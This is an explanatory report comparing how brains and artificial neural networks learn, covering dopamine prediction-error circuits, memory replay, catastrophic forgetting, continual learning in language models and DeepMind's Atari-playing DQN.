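# Can the brain's way of learning from memory, sensing and reward be built in software, and could it reach superintelligence?

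## What the question asks, and how brains and software learn

Animals with brains learn in several ways at once. A person remembers particular events, builds a general picture of the world from the senses, and tends to repeat actions that turned out well. Researchers have tried to make computers learn for more than sixty years, and for much of that time they looked to neuroscience and psychology for ideas. The artificial neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, takes its name and basic design from the brain. It consists of many simple units joined by connections whose strengths change during learning. The people who build AI disagree about how much more it has borrowed from the brain since then, and about whether further borrowing would help software surpass human ability in general.

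### Three meanings of reproducing the brain

"Reproducing the brain in software" can mean three different projects. The first is to copy a particular brain, neuron by neuron, so that the copy behaves as the original does. The second is to build the brain's methods of learning, such as its rehearsal of past events, into a program whose wiring does not resemble a brain's. The third is to match the brain's abilities by whatever means work, whether or not the brain uses them. This report is about the second project. It includes the other two for comparison, mostly because people tend to confuse them with the second in public discussion.

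Specialists use the word "emulation" for copying a brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines a simulation as a model that produces the same outputs as its target from the same inputs and starting conditions, whatever goes on inside it. An emulation must produce those outputs through the same internal causal process, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report's example is a language model (a neural network that learns to predict text) trained on a person's diary. It may imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent a plausible answer, because the diary contains too little information to determine what the diarist's brain was like. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

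Nobody is close to emulating a human brain. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, September 2026) announced the largest complete wiring map so far, which covers the central nervous system of a male fruit fly. The map has just over 166,000 neurons, while a human brain has 86 billion. Scientists cited in the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (May 2026) expect full emulations of the fruit fly and larval zebrafish brains in three to eight years, and of a human brain in a few decades.

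Even a complete map of a brain's connections lacks details needed to simulate it. Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that the fly map records how many connections run from one neuron to another, but not the exact strength and delay of each synapse (the junction between two neurons) or the electrical properties of each cell. Modellers guess these, take them from the literature or fit them. Simulating more neurons does not supply the missing details. According to Tangermann, in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, a team at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany has shown that its JUPITER machine can run a network with as many neurons as the human cortex, about 20 billion. But the physicist Thomas Nowotny remarked of such work that a simulation the size of a brain is still not a simulation of the brain.

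Language models are the main example of software that matches the brain's abilities by other means. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone writes in Asterisk that the transformer, the network design they run on, owes little to the brain. He says that by around 2020 many in the field had accepted the "bitter lesson" described by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, that general methods with huge amounts of computation and data beat hand-crafted designs, whether or not the brain inspired them. But the line between brain-like and other software is not sharp, because a language model is still a neural network and its developers also train it with rewards, a method with roots in animal psychology. One therefore has to ask which mechanisms in each system its builders took from the brain.

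A second distinction is between superhuman performance and superintelligence. A system is superhuman if it outperforms the best humans at a particular task or in a particular domain. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from DeepMind, became superhuman after 4.9 million games against itself, according to *The intertwined quest for understanding biological intelligence and creating artificial intelligence*, a Stanford essay from about 2018. But it only plays Go. A superintelligent system would far exceed the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Go has fixed rules and an undisputed winner, and a program can lose a million games without harming anyone. Little of people's work is like that. Superhuman play in Go is therefore evidence about superintelligence only to the extent that the method behind it would still work without those conditions.

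### The brain parts involved

Six parts of the brain matter for what follows. Each does more than one thing, and the single job given here is a simplification.

The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, builds up general knowledge of the world from the senses, slowly and over many experiences. The hippocampus, deep in the brain, stores new events quickly. The striatum, part of a group of structures below the cortex called the basal ganglia, learns which actions are likely to turn out well. It learns from a signal sent by dopamine neurons, cells that release the chemical dopamine. This signal, called the reward prediction error, is the difference between the reward expected and the reward received. The hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, produces drives such as hunger and the urge for company. The brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord, runs inborn reactions,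 such as the response to a sudden looming shape.

Marblestone, following the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, describes the hypothalamus and brainstem as largely fixed by evolution, while the cortex, hippocampus and striatum do most of the learning within a lifetime. On this view, squirrels and humans have learning machinery with a similar layout, and their skills differ so much largely because they find different things rewarding from birth.

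### How a neural network learns

A neural network turns inputs into outputs through layers of connected units. Each connection has a weight, an adjustable number that sets how strongly one unit's activity affects the next. The weights together store what the network has learned and are roughly comparable to the strengths of synapses. They start out random, so the network's output is random at first too.

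Suppose a network receives photographs of a frying pan and has to output the probability that the onions in it are burnt. It outputs 0.3 for a picture in which they are black. A formula turns the distance between 0.3 and the right answer, 1, into a single number, the loss. An algorithm called backpropagation then works backwards through the layers and calculates, for every weight, how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. Each weight *w* then moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss *L*:

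new *w* = old *w* − *η* × (∂*L*/∂*w*)

Here ∂*L*/∂*w* is the result of the backward calculation, and *η*, the learning rate, is a small number that keeps any one example from changing *w* too much. Training repeats this update over a very large number of examples.

It is unclear how the brain does the equivalent. The Stanford essay illustrates the difficulty with a bad tennis stroke, where the brain would have to identify which of some 100 trillion synapses were to blame. A synapse can change only in response to what physically reaches it, such as the activity of the two neurons it joins and chemical signals about reward or error, and none of these obviously does what backpropagation does. A synapse is also much more complex than a weight, which is a single number. A synapse in the hippocampus contains a network of reactions among hundreds of kinds of molecules, and theoretical work suggests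 that some of this complexity may be essential to memory.

In the onion example, a person has to label the pictures. Two other kinds of training don't need such labels, and both have parallels in animals.

Self-supervised learning takes the right answer from the data. The developer hides part of a text, an image or a video, usually the part that comes next, and the network predicts it. Given "stir the rice until it turns", a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next word. It is about 0.7 if that probability was one half, and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Since every word in every document can serve as a test, training material is plentiful.

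In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward that scores outcomes. It becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to a higher reward than expected. A reward gives the program less information than a prediction error in self-supervised learning, which comes with the correct answer. A reward of 3 out of 10 doesn't show what would have earned a 10, and it may arrive long after the step that mattered. Temporal difference learning deals with this delay by correcting each prediction of future reward against the one made a moment later. Because a program that learns from rewards is not limited to imitating its data, it can find moves that no human ever made. Developers of language models use self-supervised learning on a mass of text first, then reinforcement learning.

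### Which brain functions have a counterpart

The table compares five functions of the brain with their closest counterparts in software, using the example of one person learning to cook a risotto. Replay means reactivating stored experiences to learn from them again. A context window is the text and other data that a language model can take into account at one time. Its contents do not change the model's weights.

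| Brain function | Main brain part | Software counterpart | Learning to cook a risotto | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast memory of events | Hippocampus | A store of past experiences for replay; a language model's context window; saved notes | Remembering that on Tuesday the rice stuck to the pan | Loose |
| Slow general knowledge | Cortex | The weights of a trained network | After thirty risottos, a feel for how much stock the rice will take | Loose |
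| Sensing | Cortex | Networks that process images and sound | Seeing from the grains that it is time to add stock | Close for vision |
| Learning from reward | Dopamine neurons and striatum | Reinforcement learning from a reward prediction error | The dish tastes better than expected with more butter, so more butter goes in next time | Close |
| Innate drives | Hypothalamus and brainstem | A reward formula that programmers write, or a score learned from human ratings | Hunger, a liking for fat and salt, pleasure at the guests' approval | Disputed |

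Brains and software match best in how they learn from reward. Experiments on animal conditioning inspired temporal difference learning, and neuroscientists later used its mathematics to interpret what dopamine neurons do. Marblestone writes that *some* dopamine responses closely parallel a reward prediction error. This supports a close match for the error signal, but not for everything that makes an animal want things.

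There are two kinds of evidence for vision. Engineers copied parts of the brain's design, including processing images in successive stages and the map-like layout of the visual cortex. The Stanford essay also reports that researchers found that networks trained on a task often develop internal activity strikingly similar to recordings from animals performing the same task. This similarity is in what the network ends up computing, and doesn't show that the network learned the way an animal does. The same essay criticizes how many labelled examples such systems needed. This evidence also doesn't cover smell, such as the smell of rice about to burn.

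For both kinds of memory, the match between brain and software is loose. The cortex and a neural network both change gradually over many examples, but they probably do not use the same rule. Transformer's early 2026 article *Teaching AI to learn* describes how the hippocampus stores new events in groups of neurons that overlap relatively little, so that the memory of Tuesday's burnt rice does not overwrite the memory of Monday's success. This is the fast half of a theory of fast and slow memory systems that DeepMind's early game-playing programs drew on. A language model can also save notes quickly, but they are stored in a file outside the network and never become part of its general knowledge by themselves.

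People disagree about whether software needs innate drives. Marblestone holds that AI research has largely mastered network designs and learning rules but has neglected the question of what to reward, whereas evolution gave the brain many specific rewards, such as those for play, company and copying one's elders. Marblestone grants that the details of the theory behind this are far from validated. Many AI researchers think that a sufficiently large language model can do without such built-in rewards, in which case the gap in the last row doesn't matter.

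### Why fixed weights matter

A cook keeps learning with every meal, but a language model normally stops learning when its developer releases it. *TFGN* (2026), a paper that proposes a way around this, states that every leading language model in use is frozen at its last training checkpoint. If a user tells a chatbot that its answer was good, the model's weights don't change. When the chatbot seems to remember something from last month, the software around it has saved a note and put the text back into the context window. Several models now have windows that hold one to two million tokens (words or pieces of words), and two million tokens is about 25 novels. The chatbot can't recall anything that has dropped out of the window and isn't in a note.

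Developers could in principle keep training a released model on the new data it receives, but catastrophic forgetting stands in the way. This is the sudden loss of earlier learning when a network is trained on something new. It happens because the network uses the same weights for many tasks, so changing them for a new task disrupts old ones. In the *TFGN* experiments, models just trained on the programming language JavaScript responded to mathematics prompts with fragments of JavaScript.

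O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, measured the effect in Qwen3, a family of openly available models. They invented twenty facts, including one about a metal that melts when cooled, and trained a model on them one after another. They then asked it new questions about the first nineteen. The model got 1% of the questions right when they had taught each fact by repeating it in two fixed forms, and 46% when they had used 24 varied examples per fact.

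Teaching the later facts with varied examples raised retention of the early ones by about 38 percentage points. Teaching the early facts that way had no measurable effect on how well they were retained. The models also kept traces of facts they seemed to have forgotten. When a model trained by repetition failed every question about a fact, it typically still kept about two thirds of the extra probability that training had given to the plain statement of that fact. The experiment used small models, with four to eight billion weights, and only twenty facts. Even so, 46% is a poor score, and the original model got 91% right, under more lenient marking, when the fact was in its prompt.

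The missing ability is called continual learning, which means acquiring knowledge and skills throughout use without losing earlier ones. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the term has recently broadened. The field used to focus on changing a model's weights, but now also counts memories and skill libraries in the harness, the software around a model that feeds it inputs, carries out its actions and controls what it may remember. A claim that a system "learns continually" may therefore mean only that it saves useful notes, with no change to its weights.

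The main disagreement is over whether notes are enough. In a 2025 post for the Dwarkesh Podcast, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that companies struggle to get humanlike work out of language models because the models lack some fundamental capabilities, above all continual learning. Transformer reports that he did not then expect a solution within the next few years. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence and says he wants agents that never stop learning, though he also considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, whom Transformer quotes, disagrees with them and expects larger systems of the present kind to produce something indistinguishable from human learning without any special remedy. The scores of O'Neill and colleagues give Lambert some support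 on single facts, since the model did better with a fact in its prompt than with a fact in its weights. They do not settle whether a skill that takes a person years to acquire could be written down in a prompt.

Fixed weights also help keep safety tests valid. Developers test a model for dangerous behaviour before they release it, and the Mint opinion piece *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?* points out that the results hold only as long as the model in use is the one they tested. A model that kept learning after those tests could pick up dangerous behaviour as well as useful skills.

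## The dopamine circuit that computes a learning error

The brain and software match best in how they learn from reward, and most of the evidence comes from dopamine neurons in the midbrain. Since the 1990s, many neuroscientists have held that the firing of these cells follows the error term of temporal difference (TD) learning. For most of that time, the evidence was a resemblance between recordings and simulations, and nobody knew which cells did the subtraction that produces the error. In 2025, a Harvard laboratory traced the subtraction to a small circuit in the mouse brain. By then, other researchers were arguing that the brain uses a different learning rule.

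### Monkeys, juice and a light

The neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz recorded from single dopamine neurons in awake monkeys. In one task, a monkey got a drop of fruit juice for touching a lever when a small light came on. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days, they fired the burst when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, firing dropped well below its resting rate when the juice was due. This was more than a second after the light, and nothing in between marked the time.

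Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, concluded that these cells' response to juice depends on whether the monkey expects it, since the same drop set them off before training but not after. They also showed that TD learning reproduces all three patterns. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto had introduced the algorithm in the early 1980s, but it was slow to reach neuroscience. A first paper applying it to Schultz's recordings was rejected seven times before it appeared in 1996, according to the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *From Conditioning Monkeys to Drug Addiction* (2013).

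### The error, worked through

At each moment *t* the learner holds a prediction, *V*(*t*), of all the reward still to come. The TD error, *δ*, compares that prediction with what the next moment brings:

*δ*(*t*) = *r*(*t*) + *γV*(*t* + 1) − *V*(*t*)

This is the reward, plus the discounted next prediction, minus the current prediction. The discount factor *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less than near ones. The learner then corrects the earlier prediction by a fraction *α* of the error, where *α* is the learning rate:

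new *V*(*t*) = old *V*(*t*) + *α* × *δ*(*t*)

Suppose the juice is worth 10, *γ* is 0.9 per step and *α* is one half. In each trial a light comes on, and the juice arrives after a pause. Nothing warns the monkey that the light is coming, so its prediction before the light stays at zero.

On the first trial the monkey predicts nothing, so the juice produces an error of 10 − 0 = 10. Half of that is added to the prediction for the pause, which becomes 5. On the second trial the juice produces a smaller error, 10 − 5 = 5. But the prediction now rises when the pause begins, which produces an error of 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 before any juice arrives. Half of this is added to the prediction for the light, which becomes 2.25. On the third trial the light itself produces an error of 0.9 × 2.25, or about 2.

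| Trial | Error when the light comes on | Error when the pause begins | Error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| After many trials | 8.1 | 0 | 0 |
| After many trials, juice omitted | 8.1 | 0 | −10 |

The top row and the bottom two rows show the three patterns Schultz recorded. The rows between show how the algorithm gets from the top pattern to the bottom two. The algorithm treats a rise in the prediction like a reward, so it can correct an early prediction without waiting for the juice or remembering the whole trial.

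The formula also accounts for an older finding called blocking. If a rat has learned that a light predicts food, and an experimenter then adds a sound to the light, the rat learns nothing about the sound, because the light already predicts the food and there is no error to learn from. Blocking made it possible to test whether dopamine causes learning or merely accompanies it. Steinberg and colleagues stimulated rats' dopamine neurons in a blocking task, and the rats did learn about the added cue (described in Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026, *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*).

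### Replacing the reward with a pulse of dopamine

None of this showed how a brain could carry out the subtraction. In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) looked for the answer in the lateral nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, and in the dopamine neurons that send fibres to it.

A natural reward such as water triggers learning in many parts of the brain at once, so the researchers instead stimulated the dopamine fibres directly using optogenetics, a technique that makes chosen cells respond to light. They adjusted the stimulation until it released about as much dopamine as an 8-microlitre drop of water. In each trial, a mouse smelled one of two odours for a second. In three out of four trials with one odour, stimulation followed half a second after the odour ended. Stimulation never followed the other odour.

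Over days of training, dopamine release in five mice took on the features of a TD error. It rose at the first odour and dipped when the stimulation did not come, and the stimulation had less effect when the odour had predicted it. In another five mice, the researchers delivered the stimulation half a second later, and the dip came later too. Three control mice, whose dopamine neurons did not respond to the light, developed neither the rise nor the dip.

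The learned responses were only about 5% as large as the response to a drop of water given without a preceding odour. Campbell and colleagues suggest that they may have stimulated too little tissue, on only one side of the brain, or that a natural reward supplies something more. If the second explanation is right, a reward does more in this circuit than produce a pulse of dopamine.

Recordings from the striatum showed where the learning happened. The striatum's two main cell types are D1 and D2 neurons, named after the dopamine receptors they carry. The D1 neurons responded increasingly strongly to the first odour during training, while the D2 neurons did not. The D1 neurons also did not respond to the dopamine release itself. The prediction *V* should behave the same way, growing with experience of what follows the odour but not reacting to the reward when it comes.

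### From prediction to error

If D1 activity stands for *V*, then driving the D1 neurons artificially should make the dopamine neurons produce *δ*. Campbell and colleagues tried this in mice with no odour training. They used seven patterns of stimulation: one-second and two-second trains at 20 pulses a second, three-second trains at 5, 10 and 20 pulses a second, and ramps from 0 to 40 and from 40 to 0 pulses a second.

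The D1 neurons followed each pattern closely, but the dopamine neurons responded to changes in it. A steady train produced a burst at its start and a dip at its end, both larger at higher rates. The two ramps ran through the same rates in opposite orders but had very different effects. The falling ramp, which started abruptly, set off a strong burst and then a long decline. The rising ramp raised dopamine only a little, and a marked dip followed when it stopped.

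A simple filter describes how dopamine release depends on D1 activity. It adds the D1 neurons' most recent activity, with a positive weight, to their slightly earlier activity, with a negative weight. When a train of pulses begins, only the positive term contributes, so dopamine jumps. The negative term then begins to offset it. When the train stops, the positive term fades first and the remaining negative term lowers dopamine. When fitted to six of the patterns and tested on the seventh, a filter of this kind accounted for 81% of the variation in dopamine release across such tests. More complicated filters did no better.

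The balance between the two parts of the filter sets the discount factor. In continuous time, and with no reward, the TD error becomes

*δ* = d*V*/d*t* + ln(*γ*) × *V*

A steady prediction produces no error when there is no discounting, because *γ* is 1 and its logarithm is 0, but it produces a constant negative error when *γ* is below 1 and the logarithm is negative. A discounted prediction should grow as the reward approaches, so one that stays level means the reward is getting no closer. As this predicts, dopamine in the mice settled below its resting level during long trains, and lower still at higher rates. A filter with *γ* fixed at 1 fitted the data substantially worse.

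Campbell and colleagues estimated *γ* at 0.53 per second from the firing of 55 dopamine neurons. At that rate, a reward one second away counts for 53% of an immediate one, and a reward three seconds away for 15%. The estimate is close to the 0.56 that an earlier study obtained from mice waiting for rewards, but another study found about 0.9, which would leave a reward three seconds away with 73% of its value. None of these values fits an animal that works for hours towards a meal. Campbell and colleagues suggest that neurons with different discount factors might together cover a wider range of delays. They have not yet linked the filter to choices between early and late rewards.

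Unexpectedly, stimulating D1 neurons made dopamine neurons fire, with a peak within a tenth of a second, even though D1 neurons are inhibitory and some connect directly to dopamine neurons. The most likely explanation is that D1 neurons also inhibit other cells that normally inhibit the dopamine neurons. It is not yet known which cells these are.

The mice had never learned the task, so the circuit apparently can do the subtraction without training and needs experience only to supply the predictions. "Hardwired" in the paper's title should be read in that sense. The mice were adults that had learned many other things, so the experiment does not show that the circuit works this way from birth.

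To check that the circuit matters for real rewards, the researchers trained six thirsty mice to expect water after an odour and then injected the lateral accumbens with muscimol, a drug that quiets neurons. After the injection, dopamine neurons responded less to the odour and much more to the water that followed, as if the mice no longer expected it. The neurons' response to water given without the odour did not change. The researchers found the same kind of filter in two other regions of the striatum.

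Kauê Costa, a psychologist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, said the work would be stronger if stimulating the circuit changed the animals' choices, since the odour training only altered their facial movements. Costa added that other brain regions could still have contributed, because the mice were awake (Mesa, 2026, *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*).

### Looking back for causes

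Vijay Mohan Namboodiri, a neuroscientist at the University of California, San Francisco, thinks the TD formula describes the wrong process. Namboodiri's essay in The Transmitter, *Dopamine and the need for alternative theories*, gives the example of a person who feels sick soon after eating at a new restaurant, thinks back over the day, settles on the restaurant as the cause, and avoids it from then on. In 2022 Huijeong Jeong, Namboodiri and colleagues turned this idea into a model called ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations). A TD learner stores what tends to follow each cue, whereas an ANCCR learner stores what tends to come before each important event. In this model, dopamine signals that an event is important enough to search for its cause.

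The two kinds of memory can differ widely. Suppose a tone comes before every reward, but only one tone in ten leads to a reward. The chance of a reward is 10% looking forward from a tone, while the chance that a tone came first is 100% looking back from a reward. An animal that stores the second number can work out the first by multiplying it by the number of rewards per tone, here one tenth.

The 2022 paper compared the models in 11 experiments, and ANCCR predicted dopamine release better than the classic TD model in every one, according to The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine's link to reward*. For instance, when mice repeatedly received sugar without warning, their dopamine response grew, as ANCCR predicted, whereas the classic model predicted it would shrink. Namboodiri also objects that a TD learner has to track the time since every cue that might turn out to matter, and argues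 that no animal could do this. Schultz and colleagues conceded in 1997 that virtually nothing was known about how the brain represents a cue over such intervals.

Naoshige Uchida, who leads the Harvard laboratory behind the circuit study, replied in *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?* in The Transmitter. Uchida's group had put mice in a virtual corridor and suddenly moved them closer to or further from a reward. Dopamine briefly jumped or fell, as a signal of change should, but ANCCR did not reproduce this in Uchida's simulations.

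Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), from the same laboratory, tested this directly in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*. They taught mice that odour A led to water three times in four, then gave some mice extra water at other times. For one group the extra water came without warning, and for another it came after a new odour, C. In both groups odour A now came before only half of all the water, so the simplest backward-looking account predicts that both would lose interest in A equally. But only the mice given water without warning began to lick less after odour A. Their dopamine response to it also fell sharply, while the other group's fell less.

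TD learning can explain the difference. Unannounced water raises the prediction between trials, so the prediction rises less when odour A arrives. However, Qian and colleagues had to choose carefully how their model represented the time between trials. One standard version predicted no change in either group, and another predicted a drop in both. In the version that worked best, the mouse grew more confident during the wait that the next trial was near. They designed that version by hand, though small neural networks trained on the TD error developed something similar by themselves. This flexibility is Namboodiri's other complaint about the theory, since its defenders can look for another version of TD if one fails.

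In January 2026, Namboodiri's laboratory argued in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues, 2026) that the mice may have treated odours A and C as alike. If so, water that followed C would have confirmed a general memory that an odour comes before water, and this would have preserved the response to A. This explanation reconciles ANCCR with the experiment by adding an assumption to the original model, so both sides have now adjusted their models to fit the result.

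The new evidence in the same paper is harder to explain with TD learning. Jeong and colleagues taught mice that each of two tones led to sugar water half the time. They then stopped rewarding tone A until the mice ignored it. During this phase, one group heard only tone A, while another also heard tone B and still got sugar after it. When sugar again followed tone A, the first group responded within a few trials. The second group had to relearn the connection, and 40% never did. ANCCR predicts this difference because, in that model, a memory of what comes before sugar can change only when sugar arrives. Suppressing dopamine when the sugar arrived protected the memory. Several prediction-error models failed to reproduce the difference between the groups, and the one that did reproduce it failed to reproduce the result of the dopamine experiment.

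*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026), also from Namboodiri's laboratory, found that mice needed an average of 94 pairings of a tone with sugar to learn the link when the pairings were a minute apart, but only 8.8 when they were ten minutes apart. The total training time did not differ significantly. ANCCR predicts this result. Standard TD models can be made to fit it but do not predict it, because the modeller picks the learning rate *α*. If the finding holds generally, fitting more examples into the same hour does not help a brain learn more, although it usually helps software.

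Namboodiri accepted that the D1 and dopamine neurons carry out the temporal difference computation, but told Mesa that the circuit data do not "totally rule out" ANCCR, which also involves comparing the present state with the previous one. That seems a fair reading. Campbell and colleagues give strong evidence for how the dopamine signal arises in this circuit, and the dispute is increasingly about what the rest of the brain does with it.

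### More than one signal

Even researchers who accept the TD account no longer think that dopamine carries a single number to the whole brain. In Schultz's experiments, only 55 to 80% of dopamine neurons responded in the way described. When a team that included Nathaniel Daw, a computational neuroscientist at Princeton, recorded from mice navigating a virtual maze, some dopamine neurons responded to movement and others to what the mice saw. Daw, who had assumed that the standard model would explain the data, told The Transmitter, "I was just so blinded." Other groups have found dopamine neurons that respond to threats but not to rewards, and a dopamine signal in songbirds that tracks mistakes in the bird's own song.

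Daw and colleagues now propose that each dopamine neuron computes a prediction error from its own limited selection of inputs, and that the full error exists only across the population. Their proposal keeps the formula but drops the idea of one shared signal. *Brain’s Reward Center Tracks Not Just What, But When Rewards Arrive*, from Neuroscience News, describes a study that revises the formula's other main quantity, *V*. A team including Uchida found that dopamine neurons represent each future reward separately, along with the time it is due, rather than adding the rewards into one discounted sum as *V* does.

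Dopamine also reflects errors in predicting events other than reward. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) let rats learn that one neutral cue followed another, with no reward involved. Dopamine release in the striatum still tracked the rats' errors in predicting the second cue. The standard formula gives an error of zero here, because *r* and *V* are both zero throughout. The result suggests that dopamine may also help an animal learn how its surroundings work, a task that self-supervised learning performs in software.

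### What the rule takes as given

By the early 1990s TD learning had produced a strong backgammon program, and later game-playing programs also learned to predict the value of a position. So an error of the same mathematical form seems to guide some learning in mice, monkeys and machines. This is good evidence that the rule is useful, since it works for such different learners and tasks.

It is much weaker evidence that the rule could produce general intelligence. The formula starts from a reward, *r*, and Daw points out that it is still unclear how the brain decides what a reward is worth. The formula also needs a suitable description of the situation. Even for a task with a few smells and some water, Qian and colleagues had to design that description or train a network to find it. Mice also have the circuit, and if people have much the same one, as seems likely, their much greater ability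 must come largely from something else.

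## The Atari player that rehearsed its memories

A neural network that learns from each prediction error only as it arises is prone to catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites old. Animals mostly avoid this, and in 1995 three researchers attributed that to how the hippocampus and the cortex divide the work of learning. In 2013 DeepMind used a similar arrangement in a program that learned to play Atari video games from the screen and the score.

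### How new learning overwrites old

Psychologists have long studied forgetting with lists of word pairs. People first learn pairs such as locomotive–dishtowel, then learn new pairs with the same first words, such as locomotive–banana. They gradually forget the first list, but can still recall more than half of it once they know the second well. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen gave a small neural network a similar task. The network forgot the first list almost completely before it got anything right on the second.

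McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, linked this failure to the shared weights that make networks useful. They trained a network on facts about plants and animals. Because similar animals shared weights, the network could apply what it had learned about robins and canaries to a sparrow after learning only that a sparrow is a bird.

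They then taught it that penguins are birds that swim and cannot fly. When they repeated the penguin facts alone, the network learned them quickly, but it also began to treat all animals, and to a lesser extent plants, as swimmers that cannot fly. When they mixed the penguin facts in with the old ones, it learned more slowly and forgot almost nothing.

A toy example shows why mixing helps. Suppose a network predicts whether a bird flies by adding two weights, one for birds in general and one for the species. The right answer is 1 for robins and canaries and 0 for penguins. All weights start at zero, and each correction changes both weights used in the prediction by the same small amount.

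| Training | Bird weight | Robin weight | Penguin weight | Prediction for robin | Prediction for penguin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robins and canaries | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Then penguins alone | 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.33 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Or then all three, mixed | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 1 | 0 |

Training on penguins alone lowers the shared weight, which also lowers the prediction for robins. Mixed training keeps correcting that damage until the weights work for all three birds.

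A designer could instead give every fact its own weights. But Robert French pointed out in 1991 that reducing the overlap between facts in a network also makes it less able to use what they have in common. A network with no overlap would have to learn about sparrows from scratch, even if it already knew about other birds.

### A fast memory that trains a slow one

McClelland and colleagues proposed that mammals have both kinds of memory. The hippocampus, whose memories overlap little, stores an event as a compressed record of the activity across the cortex. Later, a fragment of the event or random activity during sleep can reactivate the whole stored pattern. The hippocampus then recreates the event in the cortex, where synapses change slightly each time. Because the hippocampus alternates between many old and new events, the cortex learns from a mixture of them. Eventually the cortex holds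 the memory without help from the hippocampus, which is what consolidation means here.

The theory explains why damage to the hippocampus harms recent memories more than older ones, even though ordinary forgetting would leave the older ones weaker. In 1957 William Scoville and Brenda Milner described a patient, H.M., after an operation that removed much of the hippocampal system on both sides of the brain. H.M. could barely remember new events, or those of the weeks and months before the operation, but kept older memories and normal intelligence. Similarly, rats that lost the hippocampus within a day of a frightening experience later showed no sign of remembering where it had happened, while rats that lost it weeks afterwards remembered much better.

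Not everyone accepts the theory, and its supporters have revised it. Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland (2016) added that the cortex can learn quickly when new information fits existing knowledge. Researchers also know more about how the hippocampus can store an event at once. Quanta Magazine's *A new type of neuroplasticity rewires the brain after a single experience* (2026) traces one mechanism to recordings that Jeffrey Magee's group made in 2014 from dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs.

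### Experiments that disrupt or strengthen replay

The first evidence for replay came in 1994, when Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton recorded 50 to 100 hippocampal neurons at a time in rats. Neurons that had fired together while a rat explored also tended to fire together when it later rested or slept, but not when it slept before exploring. The neurons fired together again during sharp-wave ripples, bursts of activity that last about a tenth of a second. Recordings alone cannot show that memory depends on these bursts.

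Interventions provide better evidence. In 2009 Gabrielle Girardeau, Michaël Zugaro and colleagues in Paris detected ripples in sleeping rats and cut them short with an electrical pulse. The rats were learning which three arms of an eight-armed maze held food, and they did worse than rats that received the pulses just after the ripples. In 2016 Zugaro's group strengthened the process instead. Rats saw two objects for three minutes, which is normally too short for them to remember the objects' positions the next day. They did remember when the researchers stimulated the cortex just after each ripple, but not when the same stimulation came at other times.

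What the hippocampus replays also matters. József Csicsvari's group in Austria taught rats where to find food in two enclosures, then silenced hippocampal neurons whenever their activity during sleep resembled their activity in one of the two. The rats' memory of the food locations got worse for that enclosure but not for the other, so a general effect of disturbed sleep is unlikely to explain the result.

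In 2025 a Cornell University team led by Azahara Oliva and Antonio Fernández-Ruiz found that sleeping mice replay mostly recent memories while their pupils are small and mostly older ones while their pupils are large. Interrupting ripples in the small-pupil phases impaired recall of recent learning, but interrupting them in the large-pupil phases did not affect behaviour. This supports a causal role for replay, but it suggests that the mixing is less random than in the toy example, because the brain alternates between phases for old and new memories.

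Recordings from mice suggest how the hippocampus can keep learning without disturbing the cortex. NYU Langone Health's *Newfound 'Switchboard' Helps the Brain Form New Memories Without Forgetting Older Ones* (2026) describes six mice running along a track for water. About one in four cells in one part of the hippocampus handled both incoming and outgoing signals, and fired in different patterns for each. The same cells were active in ripples during sleep. György Buzsáki, one of the study's leaders, cautioned in Technology Networks' *A neural switchboard keeps memories organized* that the team cannot draw firm conclusions about the human brain. The disruption experiments have a similar limit, since they tested only rodents' memory for places and objects.

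### From the screen to the joystick

DeepMind's program was called a deep Q-network, or DQN. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) gave it only the screen images, the changes in score, a signal when a game ended and the list of possible actions. It had no description of balls, enemies or rules.

DQN turned each image grey and shrank it to 84 by 84 pixels. It fed the last four images into a neural network at once, since a single image cannot show which way a ball is moving. The network had one output for each joystick action. Each output, written *Q*, predicted the total future reward if the program took that action now, with later rewards discounted. DQN usually chose the action with the highest *Q*. At first it acted at random, and even late in training it made a random move one time in ten to keep trying alternatives.

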